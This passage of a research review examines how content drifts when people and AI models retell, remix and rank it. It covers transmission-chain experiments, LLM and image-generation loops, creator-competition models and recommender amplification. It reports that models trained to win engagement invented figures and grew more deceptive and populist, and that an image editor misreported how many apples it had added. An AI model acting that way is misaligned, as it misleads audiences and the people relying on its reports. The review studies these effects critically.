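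An earlier experiment, *Emotional Selection in Memes* (Heath, Bell and Sternberg, 2001), measured only willingness to pass a story on. It gave 42 students twelve urban legends, each in a mildly, moderately or strongly disgusting version. In one legend, a man finds a dead rat in his soda, and he either smells it before drinking, drinks the liquid, or swallows pieces of the rat. Students were most willing to pass on the strongest versions, but no more willing to pass on the medium ones than the mild ones. For half of the legends, the version already in circulation served as the strongest one, and Heath and colleagues report that they struggled to make many of the legends more disgusting. This is consistent with selection for disgust, but it doesn't prove that retelling had pushed the legends to the limit, because they were chosen for being disgusting.

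A larger study did not find the disgust effect. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, wrote three short stories, each in two versions that differed in one detail. In one story, a disease spread through a hospital from contaminated faeces in the toilets in the disgusting version, and by touch in the neutral version. The other two stories tested negative content and threats. In the first experiment, 1,080 people retold the stories in chains of three. In the second, 1,200 others said whether they would share them, either anonymously on a large site or with friends.

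| Kind of detail | Retelling from memory | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Story survived better | Higher, both anonymously and with friends |
| Threatening | Story survived better | No difference |
| Disgusting | No difference | Lower when anonymous, no difference with friends |

The results depend partly on how survival is measured. Acerbi scored how much of the whole story was passed on. Counting only the detail that differed between versions reverses two of the three retelling results, because the disgusting detail survived better than its neutral counterpart and the threatening one did not. Both versions of the outbreak story also involved infection, which may have left little room for a difference between them. The disgust effect is therefore less certain than the earlier experiments suggest, but these results don't refute it.

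For an app with a remix button, willingness to share is a more relevant measure than memory, because the app stores the content. The evidence for a taste for extremes is also weakest for sharing. Acerbi ran his retelling and sharing experiments twice each. Counting each run separately, the version with the attention-grabbing detail did better in four of six retelling comparisons but only two of twelve sharing comparisons. He also cites a 2018 experiment by Florian van Leeuwen and colleagues, which found little preference for passing on negative or emotionally arousing material. People may like reading something, and remember it well, without wanting friends to see them share it. A ranked feed that counts watch time could still promote such an item, because watching is private.

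### Editing instead of remembering

The human experiment closest to remixing did not rely on memory. In *Faking the News*, Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn (2018) asked students to edit a BBC news story on a screen, making at least two changes, so that another person would be likely to tell it to a friend. The next student then edited the result, and each of the ten chains ran for three steps. Two of the four stories were dull, about planting trees and delays on a bridge. The other two were about a pea plant growing in a man's lung and a tiger in a Harlem apartment.

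The students exaggerated freely. In one version, the peas' half-inch growth became three miles, and a landslide in the tree story became deadly. About half of the final stories contained something impossible, such as a unicorn or a spacecraft. But when 100 new readers rated the final versions, none of the four stories was significantly more emotional than the original, and the tiger story was less emotional. Plausibility ratings fell sharply, from 6.0 to 2.8 out of 7 for the tree story.

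The four stories also became more alike in emotional strength. Their ratings ranged from 3.4 to 5.6 before editing and from 4.2 to 4.8 after three edits. Some of this change may be chance, since only 11 people rated the originals. Still, the result resembles the ChatGPT pictures that all ended up in space. The content became stranger and more uniform but did not affect people more strongly, despite an instruction to be interesting.

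Stubbersfield and colleagues note that some edits were probably better than others, and that readers on a real platform would have passed on only the best ones. In the experiment, even a clumsy joke became the next student's starting point. The researchers also liken the students' exaggerations to the changes in one of their earlier chain studies, in which urban legends became more explicitly violent as people recalled them. The urban legend result is the only one among these experiments that directly concerns violence.

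### Choosing among machine-made variants

In DarwinTunes, a web experiment on music, people chose among loops of sound and a computer made all the changes to them. Robert MacCallum and colleagues described it in *Evolution of music by public choice* (2012). The computer kept a population of 100 eight-second loops, which started out as little better than noise. Listeners rated the loops on a five-point scale, from being unable to stand them to loving them. From each batch of 20, the computer took the ten with the best ratings, combined their code in pairs, added random changes, and replaced the batch with the resulting loops. The experiment ran for 2,513 steps, and 6,931 people took part.

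The researchers tested whether the music had improved by having listeners rate loops from all stages of the experiment in random order, so that a rise in listeners' standards over time couldn't hide progress. Ratings rose quickly for roughly the first 500 or 600 steps and then stayed level. The loops had acquired clearer chords and more complex rhythms without anyone composing them.

MacCallum and colleagues used the Price equation to investigate why the levelling-off occurred. They found that the main cause was a decline in how faithfully offspring inherited their parents' qualities, rather than listeners no longer caring which loop won or the loops becoming too similar to choose between. Listeners were still selecting better music, but changes introduced during copying cancelled out the gains. This is plausible because a random change will usually spoil a loop whose parts already fit together,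 whereas it can hardly make noise worse. The average in the worked example levelled off in much the same way.

Random damage limited change in DarwinTunes, and a more faithful generator would weaken that limit. However, listeners rated the music by its appeal, and their choices led away from noise toward fairly conventional music. Thousands of people chose what they liked for more than two thousand steps without producing anything extreme. Users of Artbreeder, a website for breeding images, make similar choices outside the laboratory.

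### Conditions the laboratory leaves out

Many of the participants were students, and others were online workers doing paid tasks that took a few minutes, such as a retelling for which Acerbi paid 48 pence. None of them stood to gain followers or income from a more outrageous version, so these experiments may understate how far a creator with an audience would push content toward extremes. The experiments also used text almost entirely, and none measured whether images or video become more sexually explicit as people rework them.

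Chains of three or four people are long enough to show the direction in which content changes, but too short to show whether the change levels off. This matters less for remixing, where most lineages also seem to be short, than for trends in which thousands of people imitate one another for months.

A larger difference is that most chain results depend on people forgetting things, whereas a remix button sends the file to the generator intact. A user who sees a clip and then types ten words to make their own version is more like Bartlett's readers. The memory findings should therefore apply better to imitating a trend than to editing an existing clip. Several researchers have since given chain-experiment stories to language models, which also rebuild a text instead of copying it.

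Participants in a standard chain also have to pass the content on. When Acerbi gave people the choice, they said they would share a story 27% of the time anonymously and 18% with friends. Most items on a platform therefore go no further than the person who sees them, and small differences in appeal strongly affect which ones continue.

A ranked feed multiplies such differences. If an alarming version of a clip gets 25% more shares than a calm one in each round, and the feed shows the next audience each version in proportion to its shares, the alarming version will have about three times the calm one's audience after five rounds. A chain in which each version has only one successor can't show this, however many people take part. DarwinTunes let popular items multiply, but its listeners couldn't edit the loops, and the students who edited news stories had no audience to choose between their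 versions. None of these experiments combined people's own edits with an audience's choices.

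## Experiments in which AI models pass content on

Researchers can also run the telephone game with a language model in place of people. They give the model a text and an instruction, pass the output to a fresh copy with the same instruction, and repeat. A chain of a hundred steps costs little to run. As in the standard human chains, any drift has to come from how the text is transformed at each step.

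In early 2023, ChatGPT showed biases much like people's when it repeatedly summarized stories. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, asked it to shorten stories from five earlier studies of people, then to shorten its own summaries, for three steps in total. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis for all five experiments. The summaries kept more of the negative details than of the positive ones. They also kept slightly more of what fitted gender stereotypes than of what contradicted them, a gap of about six percentage points. The gap was widest for threats. Among statements about products such as running shoes, ChatGPT kept threatening ones, such as a warning that a strap can cause sprained ankles, at a rate about 52 percentage points higher than the others.

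One of the stories, about a girl flying to Australia, came from Bebbington and colleagues' experiments with human chains. In it, a man takes an old woman's bag, and he could be helping her or stealing it. ChatGPT interpreted most such ambiguous details negatively, as Bebbington's participants had. So a language model, like people, can add negativity to a story as well as drop its pleasant parts.

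However, most of the change came in ChatGPT's first summary, and the next two were not much more slanted. Acerbi and Stubbersfield traced the slant to the human-written training data, which is presumably full of threats and bad news. They expected most of the slant to persist in later models, because companies train models to avoid harmful output and few people would class a slant toward bad news as harmful.

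### Measuring how hard a model pulls

Three summaries in a row are too few to show where a chain ends up. Perez and colleagues ran chains of 50 steps with six models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, and four open models from Meta and Mistral. They started from 20 human-written texts and gave the model one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. They ran every combination five times, for a total of 1,800 chains. Software scored each text for length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity. The toxicity score is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the text is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

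To locate an attractor, they plotted each chain's final score against its initial score and fitted a straight line:

$$\text{final} = I + s \times \text{initial}$$

The attractor's position is the score at which the initial and final scores are equal, *I*/(1 − *s*). Each 50-step chain multiplies a text's distance from that position by *s*. The attractor's strength is 1 − *s*, the share of the distance that the chain removes.

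Suppose the line has an intercept of 0.02 and a slope of 0.2. The attractor is then at 0.025, with a strength of 0.8, and a text that starts at 0.025 stays there. A text that starts with a toxicity of 0.9 ends the chain at 0.2. Its toxicity falls to 0.06 after another 50 models and to 0.032 after 50 more.

This strength covers a whole chain, while the pull *k* in the worked example acts at every step, so the two are on different scales. If the pull in the worked example were equally strong over a whole chain, it would close about 3% of the gap per step and 12% over four steps, which is about as long as remix lineages seem to get. The pull in real chains may vary from step to step, and toxicity in particular dropped much faster at the start.

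All 72 combinations of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition, but the definition doesn't separate convergence from random change. A process that replaced every text with a random one would produce a flat line, and the formula would give the greatest possible attractor strength. Convergence also requires the final scores to bunch together. Toxicity scores did, in a narrow peak close to zero, but positivity scores sometimes didn't. In the chains of the two Llama models, positivity scores formed two clusters, one positive and one negative. A single line puts the attractor between such clusters, where few texts end up. Henrich and Boyd's model of beliefs about the moon produced a similar split.

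The strength of the pull depended heavily on the instruction. It was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased one, and further experiments that varied only the freedom in the instruction confirmed the pattern. A loose instruction leaves more for the model to fill in from its own tendencies. On a remixing platform, asking for a new video in the spirit of another resembles the "take inspiration" task, while swapping one object in an existing clip is closer to rephrasing. The same generator should therefore have a stronger pull on loose remixes than on small edits.

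Perez and colleagues also compared two of the models before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Fine-tuning strengthened the pull toward the toxicity attractor but barely moved the attractor itself, because the raw models already tended toward low toxicity. The researchers suggest that developers may have cleaned the raw models' training data. The stronger pull is the best evidence in these experiments that a safeguard trained into a model works cumulatively, with each rewriting removing some of the rudeness left by the last. But the classifier detects rude language, so these results don't extend to gore or nudity.

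The speed of the pull also differed between models, enough to change which one produced less toxic text. When the task was to take inspiration, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but Llama3-8B's were much less toxic after nine. A pre-release test that scores one output per prompt would therefore have ranked Mistral-7B as less toxic, even though its texts were more toxic by the end of the chain.

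### What a newer model does to emotion

These models are now old. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used Gemini 3.0 Flash, a much more recent Google model, and told each copy only to share the important parts of a message with the next AI agent. They ran each chain for 100 steps and repeated it 100 times.

One experiment used five versions of a social media post about leaving a job and moving to a new city, ranging from a flat announcement to capital letters and crying. Another language model rated their emotional intensity from 1 to 7. The strongest version fell from 6.75 to 3.65 and the second strongest from 5.05 to 1.50, lower than the final ratings of some milder posts. Even the flat announcement became flatter. In a test of certainty, ten texts on artificial sweeteners started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness and all ended near 4.4, so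 cautious texts became firmer and assertive ones more careful.

Another experiment gave the same career news five different emotions and tracked which one the rating model rated as dominant. At the end of each chain, one more copy of Gemini rewrote the message for a human reader.

| Emotion in the original post | Still dominant after 100 steps | After the rewrite for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
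| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Disgust almost vanished, although several studies of people found that it helps a story survive. Most of the disgusted posts turned hopeful, and most of the rest turned anxious. Anger and anxiety survived the chain in a milder form, then often became hope when the model wrote for a human reader. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that training a model to be helpful teaches it to sound positive toward people. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this training from other possible causes, and the findings for each emotion come from a single post that went through the chain 100 times.

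The two studies measured different things, so together they don't show that models went from favouring bad news in 2023 to suppressing it in 2026. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which details of a story survived, while the Gemini experiments measured the tone of the whole text. A summary can keep the sprained ankle, leave out the pleasant features of the shoe, and still have a neutral tone.

Gemini also kept more of the stronger arguments but less of the stronger feelings. When four arguments about a zoning change or a controversial campus speaker appeared in the same text, the ones that people find more persuasive kept about 25% of their content, compared with 14% for the weaker ones. When all five versions of the career post appeared in the same text, the most emotionally intense ones lost the most content.

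About 200 people per experiment then read either an original text or a version that had been through the chain. Those who read the processed version found it more polished and credible, but they remembered fewer facts and were less moved by it. The processed version would presumably do worse than the original in a feed that rewards reactions.

Repeated processing doesn't always narrow the wording. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had four models rephrase single sentences 50 times. When a model always picked its most probable next word, it soon fell into a loop. One model kept alternating between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue." When a model picked words with some randomness, as chatbots normally do, it produced far more distinct sentences. Alternating between two prompts or two models also added variety,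 although some sentences still came back. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), a study of texts that models translated back and forth, found that adding languages or models often distorted the information more. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) also cites signs of convergence when models repeatedly rewrite computer programs.

### Pictures

In the visual version of the game, one model draws a picture, another describes it, and the first draws a new picture from the description. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) ran 700 such loops for 100 rounds each. They started from 100 deliberately varied scenes and used seven levels of randomness in the descriptions.

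One loop began with a description of a prime minister studying strategy documents while trying to sell a fragile peace deal amid looming military action. The first picture showed a man in a suit against newsprint. By the 34th, the scene had become a classical library, and by the 100th, a luxurious sitting room with red sofas. The 700 final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, sports scenes, night-time cities and palace interiors. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music". Some of these motifs are dramatic, but the examples they describe are closer to stock photography than to violence or sex.

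The clustering method would sort any collection into groups, so the similarity of the pictures is better evidence than the count of 12 groups. The setup also encouraged some of this similarity. Descriptions were limited to 50 words, and the instruction asked for "vivid, artistic terms", which may partly explain the stormy weather. However, all sixteen pairings of picture and description models ended in similar clusters. The description model had far more influence than the picture model on how much the content changed from one round to the next.

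A few loops ran for up to 1,000 rounds. According to the press release reproduced in Milton's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, the pictures settled after about 100 rounds but sometimes jumped to a different generic motif several hundred rounds later. A lineage that looks settled may therefore change again, though hardly any real lineage would last long enough for this to matter.

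These loops are closer to imitating a clip than to editing it. A generator that is given the picture itself changes it in other ways. *Banana100* (Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues, 2026) applied Google's image editor Nano Banana Pro 100 times in a row to each of 13 AI-made pictures, mostly with the instruction to copy the picture exactly. After five to ten steps the copies were visibly worse, with static noise and false tints. Details also became simpler, and a cartoon character's eyes went from a blend of four colours to two. When the task was to add an apple to a table at each step, the editor sometimes stopped at seven apples while its summary reported eight, and then added a whole row at once. New objects often looked fresh while the background deteriorated.

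These results show that at least some changes have a consistent direction, toward noise and simplicity, whereas those in Kapwing's game of exact replicas might have had none. *Agent Banana* (2026) describes a subtler drift, in which each edited picture can look entirely realistic while the parts that nobody asked to change move toward the generator's usual textures and style. Ordinary quality checks may miss both kinds of change. Of the 23 automatic quality scores that Tang and colleagues tried, 21 rated noisy pictures above clean ones.

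Developers are working to remove this drift. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *ConserveEdit* that a strong open editor redrew the whole scene even in a single edit, and that repeated edits gradually zoomed in on it and repainted it. Their remedy keeps everything outside the permitted area bit-for-bit identical to the original and rejects edits that fail separate tests. It changed a protected face or text on 2% of turns, compared with 48% when they only restricted where the editor could paint. Users will welcome this, but in the worked example it amounts to pushing the generator's pull toward zero everywhere except the part the user wants to change, and that pull is what kept content from climbing indefinitely.

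### People and models in the same network

Remixing platforms combine people's ideas with a generator's tendencies, and a few experiments do the same. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) arranged contributors in five-by-five grids. One grid had only people, one had only copies of GPT-4o, and one had both. All three started with a short story about a man called John who can't find his key because his cat is playing with it. In each of 25 rounds, every contributor read neighbours' stories, picked one and elaborated on it creatively, and the new stories went to the next round.

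The people's stories stayed close to the original cat and key. GPT-4o dropped most of the original plot, and words such as "celestial", "cosmic" and "universe" spread through its stories. Independent readers found the AI-only stories the most creative. Those stories were also the most varied at first, but their diversity fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, while that of the mixed network rose by 0.098 and finished highest. Shiiku and colleagues think that people preserved elements of the story while the AI supplied novelty. The result needs to be replicated, because the 625 contributions in each condition exactly fill one grid for 25 rounds, so every comparison rests on a single network. The diversity measure also compares words more than ideas.

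Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, asked where in the writing process a person makes the most difference. Their stories passed through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. When GPT-4 Turbo handled every stage, readers rated the stories more creative than those by chains of people (5.1 against 4.35 out of 7), but the stories were far more alike, with a diversity score of 0.19 against 0.53. Two separate AI chains wrote about a researcher who treats a conscious machine as a replacement for his lost daughter. When revising, people cut or transformed parts of the plot, while the AI mostly paraphrased and embellished.

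Putting one person into an otherwise automated chain helped most at the planning stage. The stories became more varied, their creativity ratings didn't fall, and the variety lasted through all the later AI stages. Having a person do the revising also added variety but lowered the ratings. The benefit of human planning may not fully carry over to remixing apps, where people also supply the idea and the generator does the rest. The planners had to write at least 60 words, far more than most people typed to start a Sora video.

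### When a model's habits exaggerate

When nobody chooses among versions, most chains of models lead to generic content. A particular item can still become more extreme, because the chains move content toward a typical level from both above and below. Gemini made the cautious texts about sweeteners more assertive, by up to 1.8 points. GPT-4o turned a story about a lost key into a cosmic one, which made it much stranger, even if every other story in the network changed the same way.

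Many of the "Make It More" pictures from 2023 also ended up in space. Both sets of results involve OpenAI models, which may share training data, so they aren't independent. But in the story experiment, the space theme appeared even though no user was asking for more of anything, which fits The Latch's guess about the training data.

The clearest case of runaway exaggeration comes from models talking to each other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) recounts how Anthropic let copies of its model Claude Opus 4 converse freely. In over 90% of the conversations, the two copies moved from philosophy to effusive gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols with hardly any words, which Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly warmer version of what it received, so a small bias grew large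 because nothing counteracted it. This escalation happened without an audience, and a safeguard against rude language would not have prevented it because the messages became warmer and stranger, not ruder.

In Ko and Geiping's experiments, models debated controversial topics for 20 turns. Two copies of the same model ended up with style and content typical of that model. When two different models were paired, each drifted toward the other's typical style and content, but not equally. Claude Haiku influenced its partners strongly, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Content remixed by several companies' generators may therefore take on the habits of the most influential one rather than an average of them all.

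Some of these habits are social biases. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that models amplify the biases in their training data, since studies typically find stronger biases in their output than in the data or the people who wrote it. It also cites hiring experiments in which people who worked with a moderately biased model adopted its racial preferences almost exactly. If the same happens in remixing, a generator that slightly exaggerates a stereotype could change what users ask for next, an effect that experiments using only models would not detect.

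### Once somebody chooses

In the worked example's terms, a chain of models can measure the generator's usual intensity, *a*, and its pull, *k*, but not the audience's taste for intensity, *b*, because nobody in the chain chooses between versions. If *b* is 0.5, the earlier formula puts content 0.5 units above the generator's usual level when loose instructions give a pull of 0.5, and 9.5 units above it when precise edits give a pull of 0.05. These pulls are invented, but Perez and colleagues found that looser tasks produce a stronger pull, which supports the ordering. A generator whose chains all end in lighthouses could still serve a feed that grows more intense if users mostly make small, faithful edits and viewers reward the stronger ones.

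The instructions in these experiments were also neutral or asked for creativity. No user told the model to make a post more shocking, tried again after a refusal, or switched to a generator with weaker safeguards.

One experiment adds selection, though for a harmless goal. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), players tried to guess a hidden word, and each guess was scored by how close it was in meaning. A game lasted ten rounds of ten guesses, and only the best guess passed to the next player. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash improved at first but stalled after the fifth round because they kept guessing words close to the one they had received, even when it was a poor guess. Only 37% of their guesses in a game were distinct words. When people and Gemini shared the rounds, the average best score was about 88, compared with 65 for Gemini alone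 and 73 for a mixture of Gemini and GPT-5.1. Gemini also guessed better and more varied words in the groups with people.

Every group used the same rule for choosing, but some had more variety to choose from. People who type unusual requests into a generator add variety, which gives audiences more power to move content toward whatever they reward.

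## Simulations of makers competing for engagement

People in the transmission chains had nothing to gain from a more shocking version, but makers on a platform want views and adjust what they make to whatever the feed rewards. Economists study this with game theory, specifying what makers, viewers and the platform each want and working out what makers will produce. Computer scientists build simulations, increasingly with language models as the makers, the viewers or the ranking system.

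### Quality and bait

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model a platform that shows each viewer one item. Each of several makers produces one item and chooses how much quality (*q*) and how much bait (*x*) to put into it. In their Twitter example, bait means offensiveness, so the model has a stated scale of extremity. Both ingredients raise engagement. Viewers like quality and dislike bait, and they refuse any item that leaves them worse off than doing something else. Among the items a viewer would accept, the platform shows the one with the highest engagement, and a view is worth 1 to its maker. The formulas are simple:

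$$\text{engagement} = q + x \qquad \text{viewer's benefit} = q - \frac{x}{t} + \alpha \qquad \text{cost} = q + \gamma x$$

Here *t* is the viewer's tolerance for bait, *α* is what the viewer gets from an item made with no effort, and *γ* is the cost of bait, which is always lower than the cost of quality.

Suppose *t* and *α* both equal 1. Viewers will then accept one unit of bait in an item with no quality. To keep viewers, a maker must add one unit of quality to use two units of bait, and two units of quality to use three, so quality and bait rise together. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when viewers are alike, bait costs something, and no maker could gain by changing only their own plan, an item with more bait than another never has less quality.

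They looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, using the author's apparent anger to measure bait and a tweet's likes to measure quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is poor evidence for the model, because the same correlation would appear if readers simply liked angry tweets.

The effect of production costs is more surprising. No maker will spend more than 1 on an item, because a view is worth 1, and competition pushes the most ambitious items up to that limit. What the limit buys depends on prices:

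| Cost of a unit of quality | Cost of a unit of bait | Quality of the most ambitious item | Bait in the same item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

When bait takes less effort to make, makers can put more effort into quality, and viewers tolerate more bait in a better item. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when all viewers are alike, making bait easier to produce always raises the average quality of what people watch. They suggest that platforms publish their ranking criteria so that makers waste less effort working out how to game them. A generator presumably makes quality easier to produce too, which in this example leads to items that are both better made and more offensive.

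Adding makers has a much smaller effect. If bait is free and quality costs 1, the item a viewer sees contains 1.67 units of bait on average with two makers and 1.5 with a very large number. With more rivals, each maker is less likely to win and so spends less. In the theory section's worked example, a bigger pool made content more intense, but there clips varied by accident, whereas here makers anticipate their rivals. Real platforms contain both kinds of maker.

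The favorable result for quality depends on viewers having similar tolerance for bait. When tolerance varies widely, each maker has to target a small part of the audience and has little reason to improve quality. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case in which bait takes no effort to add and viewers have *N* well-separated levels of tolerance. The average quality that people watch is at most 1/*N*, compared with two-thirds if the feed ranked by quality. With enough levels of tolerance, the engagement-ranked feed can even get less engagement than the quality-ranked one, because makers respond to it by making worse content. Real audiences vary a great deal, so this case seems the better guide.

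Viewers may not benefit even when quality rises. When bait takes no effort to add and all viewers are alike, makers add bait until watching is barely better than not watching. If the feed picked items at random, makers would add no bait and put no effort into their items, but viewers would still be better off. With two kinds of viewer, either the random feed or the engagement-based one can be better for viewers.

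Other models change what the feed rewards. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), makers have no incentive to improve quality when the feed matches viewers to their favourite topics and ignores quality, but they do when it sets a minimum quality for exposure. *Spiral of Silence* (2025) finds that toxic makers who enjoy hostile reactions post more toxic content than they would if hostility put them off. A feed that counts angry replies as engagement would presumably suit them. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) proves that an imperfect generator always distorts the mix of content under any payment scheme of the kind it studies, but the proof does not show a shift toward extremes in particular. In the simulated market of *The Impact of Generative AI on Content Platforms* (2024), adding AI makers at first helped everyone by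 widening the choice, then did harm as the market became oversaturated, which fits an explanation based on the amount of content better than one based on drift toward extremes.

In Immorlica and colleagues' game, makers choose only once and never build on one another's work. The game therefore predicts how much bait a platform will carry, but not how that amount changes over a lineage of remixes.

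### When a feed strengthens a taste

The viewers in that game have fixed tastes. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, let tastes change in response to the feed. Their recommender describes every viewer and every item with a list of numbers and combines the two lists into a score, *s*. It predicts that the viewer will react positively with probability

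$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

so a score of zero means an even chance. It shows high-scoring items more often, and after each reaction it adjusts its numbers for the viewer.

The main assumption is that exposure strengthens whatever leaning a viewer already has. At a score of 0.5, the recommender predicts a positive reaction 62% of the time, but the least sensitive viewer in the simulations reacts positively 69% of the time. The recommender corrects its low prediction by raising the score and shows more items like that one, and the viewer's liking then rises above the new score as well. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the viewer has any initial leaning and the items are varied enough, the recommender's estimate of the viewer's tastes gets stronger at every update and never settles. In their simulations, the viewer ended up almost certain to like or almost certain not to like nearly every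 item.

The theorem's conclusion depends on the direction of that assumption. If exposure had no effect on taste, the predictions would be right on average and stay where they were. If exposure bored people, the same equations would pull viewers back toward indifference, as long as the updates were small. The theorem draws a large conclusion from a small assumption about people, and it can't establish whether violent or sexual clips make people want more of them.

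The process also amplifies any leaning, however slight. Someone who slightly dislikes gore will see less and less of it, so individual tastes can grow further apart while the platform's average taste stays the same. The worked example gave everyone the same constant taste for intensity, *b*. Here *b* would grow for some viewers and become more negative for others.

Kalimeris and colleagues created 100,000 items, of which 1% stood for problematic content, and simulated viewers who leaned toward it. The longer these viewers used the feed, the more likely it was to show them a problematic item, even when the researchers cut the share of such items to 0.1%. Borderline items resembled the problematic ones closely enough for the recommender to infer what the viewer might like. Removing most problematic items may therefore do little for the people most drawn to them. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender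 Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) adds that penalising harmful items in the ranking may change nothing if the calculation ignores how tastes shift.

Making the recommender update more slowly weakened the effect in simulation. At Facebook, the researchers instead cut the scores of borderline-nudity videos by 90% for people who had been seeing many of them. Those people's overall interaction with content rose by up to 2%, apparently because the feed had been showing them more of these videos than they wanted.

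Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, reach a more reassuring conclusion by keeping tastes fixed. They simulated 600 users and 600 items on topics from far left to far right, with a recommender that suggests what similar users have consumed. When new users picked at random from the recommendations, as the bots in audits of YouTube do, the share of far-right and far-left content kept growing. For a user who began with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% after 20 steps. When users chose according to their own preferences, they consumed less extreme content than when they picked from the whole catalogue without a recommender.

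Horta Ribeiro and colleagues stress that the key factor in their model is how niche a topic is, and that Japanese carpentry might behave the same way as fringe politics. They offer the model, with one set of parameters, as a possible explanation of conflicting studies and don't claim that it is realistic. The argument works well for partisan politics, where most people don't want fringe content, but poorly for a car crash or a fight, which may hold nearly everyone's attention for a few seconds whatever they think of it. The model's catalogue is also fixed, so makers can't respond to demand by producing something new.

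### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how a generator changes when a company trains it to win an audience. They used two small open models of about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, and three tasks: sales pitches for products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For the posts, they instructed the models to aim for the most likes while staying faithful to the facts.

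For each of 1,024 articles, the model wrote two posts. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members, each with a short biography, some of them film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each persona gave its thoughts on the two posts and chose the one it would like. El and Zou used these responses to train the model in two ways. In the simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, they trained it to imitate the post that most personas preferred. In the other, text feedback, they also trained it to predict the personas' thoughts. They then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new articles and had GPT-4o check the posts for harm.

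The abstract reports that a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Both figures describe Qwen after text feedback. The personas preferred the trained model's post 57.5% of the time, 7.5 percentage points above an even split. Disinformation rose from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. A post counted as disinformation if it contained a number that wasn't in the article. In El and Zou's example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the post gave 80. The check would miss a completely false story that contained no figures.

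Llama invented fewer numbers after the same training on the same task. El and Zou also repeated the whole experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether its members lived in a city.

| Model | Audience | Win rate after text feedback | Posts with invented numbers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Biographies | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama | Biographies | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
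| Qwen | Demographic profiles | 55.7% | 2.70% | 4.79% |
| Llama | Demographic profiles | 55.8% | 5.86% | 5.66% |

Each model's two figures in the "before" column should differ only by chance, because the untrained models had no exposure to either audience. They differ by one point for Qwen and nearly two for Llama. Given that much noise, Qwen's three-point rise looks real, but Llama's fall may not be.

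The abstract's other pairs of figures combine results from different models or training methods, which a reader wouldn't expect. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama after text feedback. In the election task, the 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama, but the increases in disinformation and populist rhetoric come from Qwen. The 16.3% increase in posts that promote harmful behaviour, the measure closest to violence, amounts to fewer than three extra posts per thousand. Three rounds of checking the untrained model had already given rates that varied by more than that, from 1.37% to 1.95%.

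A close reading supports a narrower finding that is still worth taking seriously. Harm rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm with the biographical audience, and in 13 of 20 with the demographic audience. Misleading sales pitches and populist language increased for every model and training method with both audiences. The share of Qwen's campaign statements containing populist language rose from about a quarter to 30%. In one case, a vague phrase about defending the Constitution became an attack on the "radical progressive left". This is a modest shift toward outrage, and it happened even though the instructions asked the model to stay true to the candidate's biography.

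In the worked example's terms, this training moves the generator's usual level, *a*, even without remixing. A company that trains its generator on likes could make every first draft slightly more heated, and a test run before that training would miss the change. Safeguards against such training are uneven. OpenAI's service blocked El and Zou from training one of its models on the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

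### Adapting to a fixed ranking

El and Zou ran one round of training, so their results can't show whether harm keeps rising. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 rounds of makers adapting to a fixed ranking system. The makers wrote web documents that compete for a place in AI-generated answers, on subjects from retail to news. In each round, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents for each query. The researchers then identified the five of 25 measurable features, such as length, headings or number of citations, that best separated the top tenth from the rest. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote about 29% of the losers, chosen at random, to look more like the winners.

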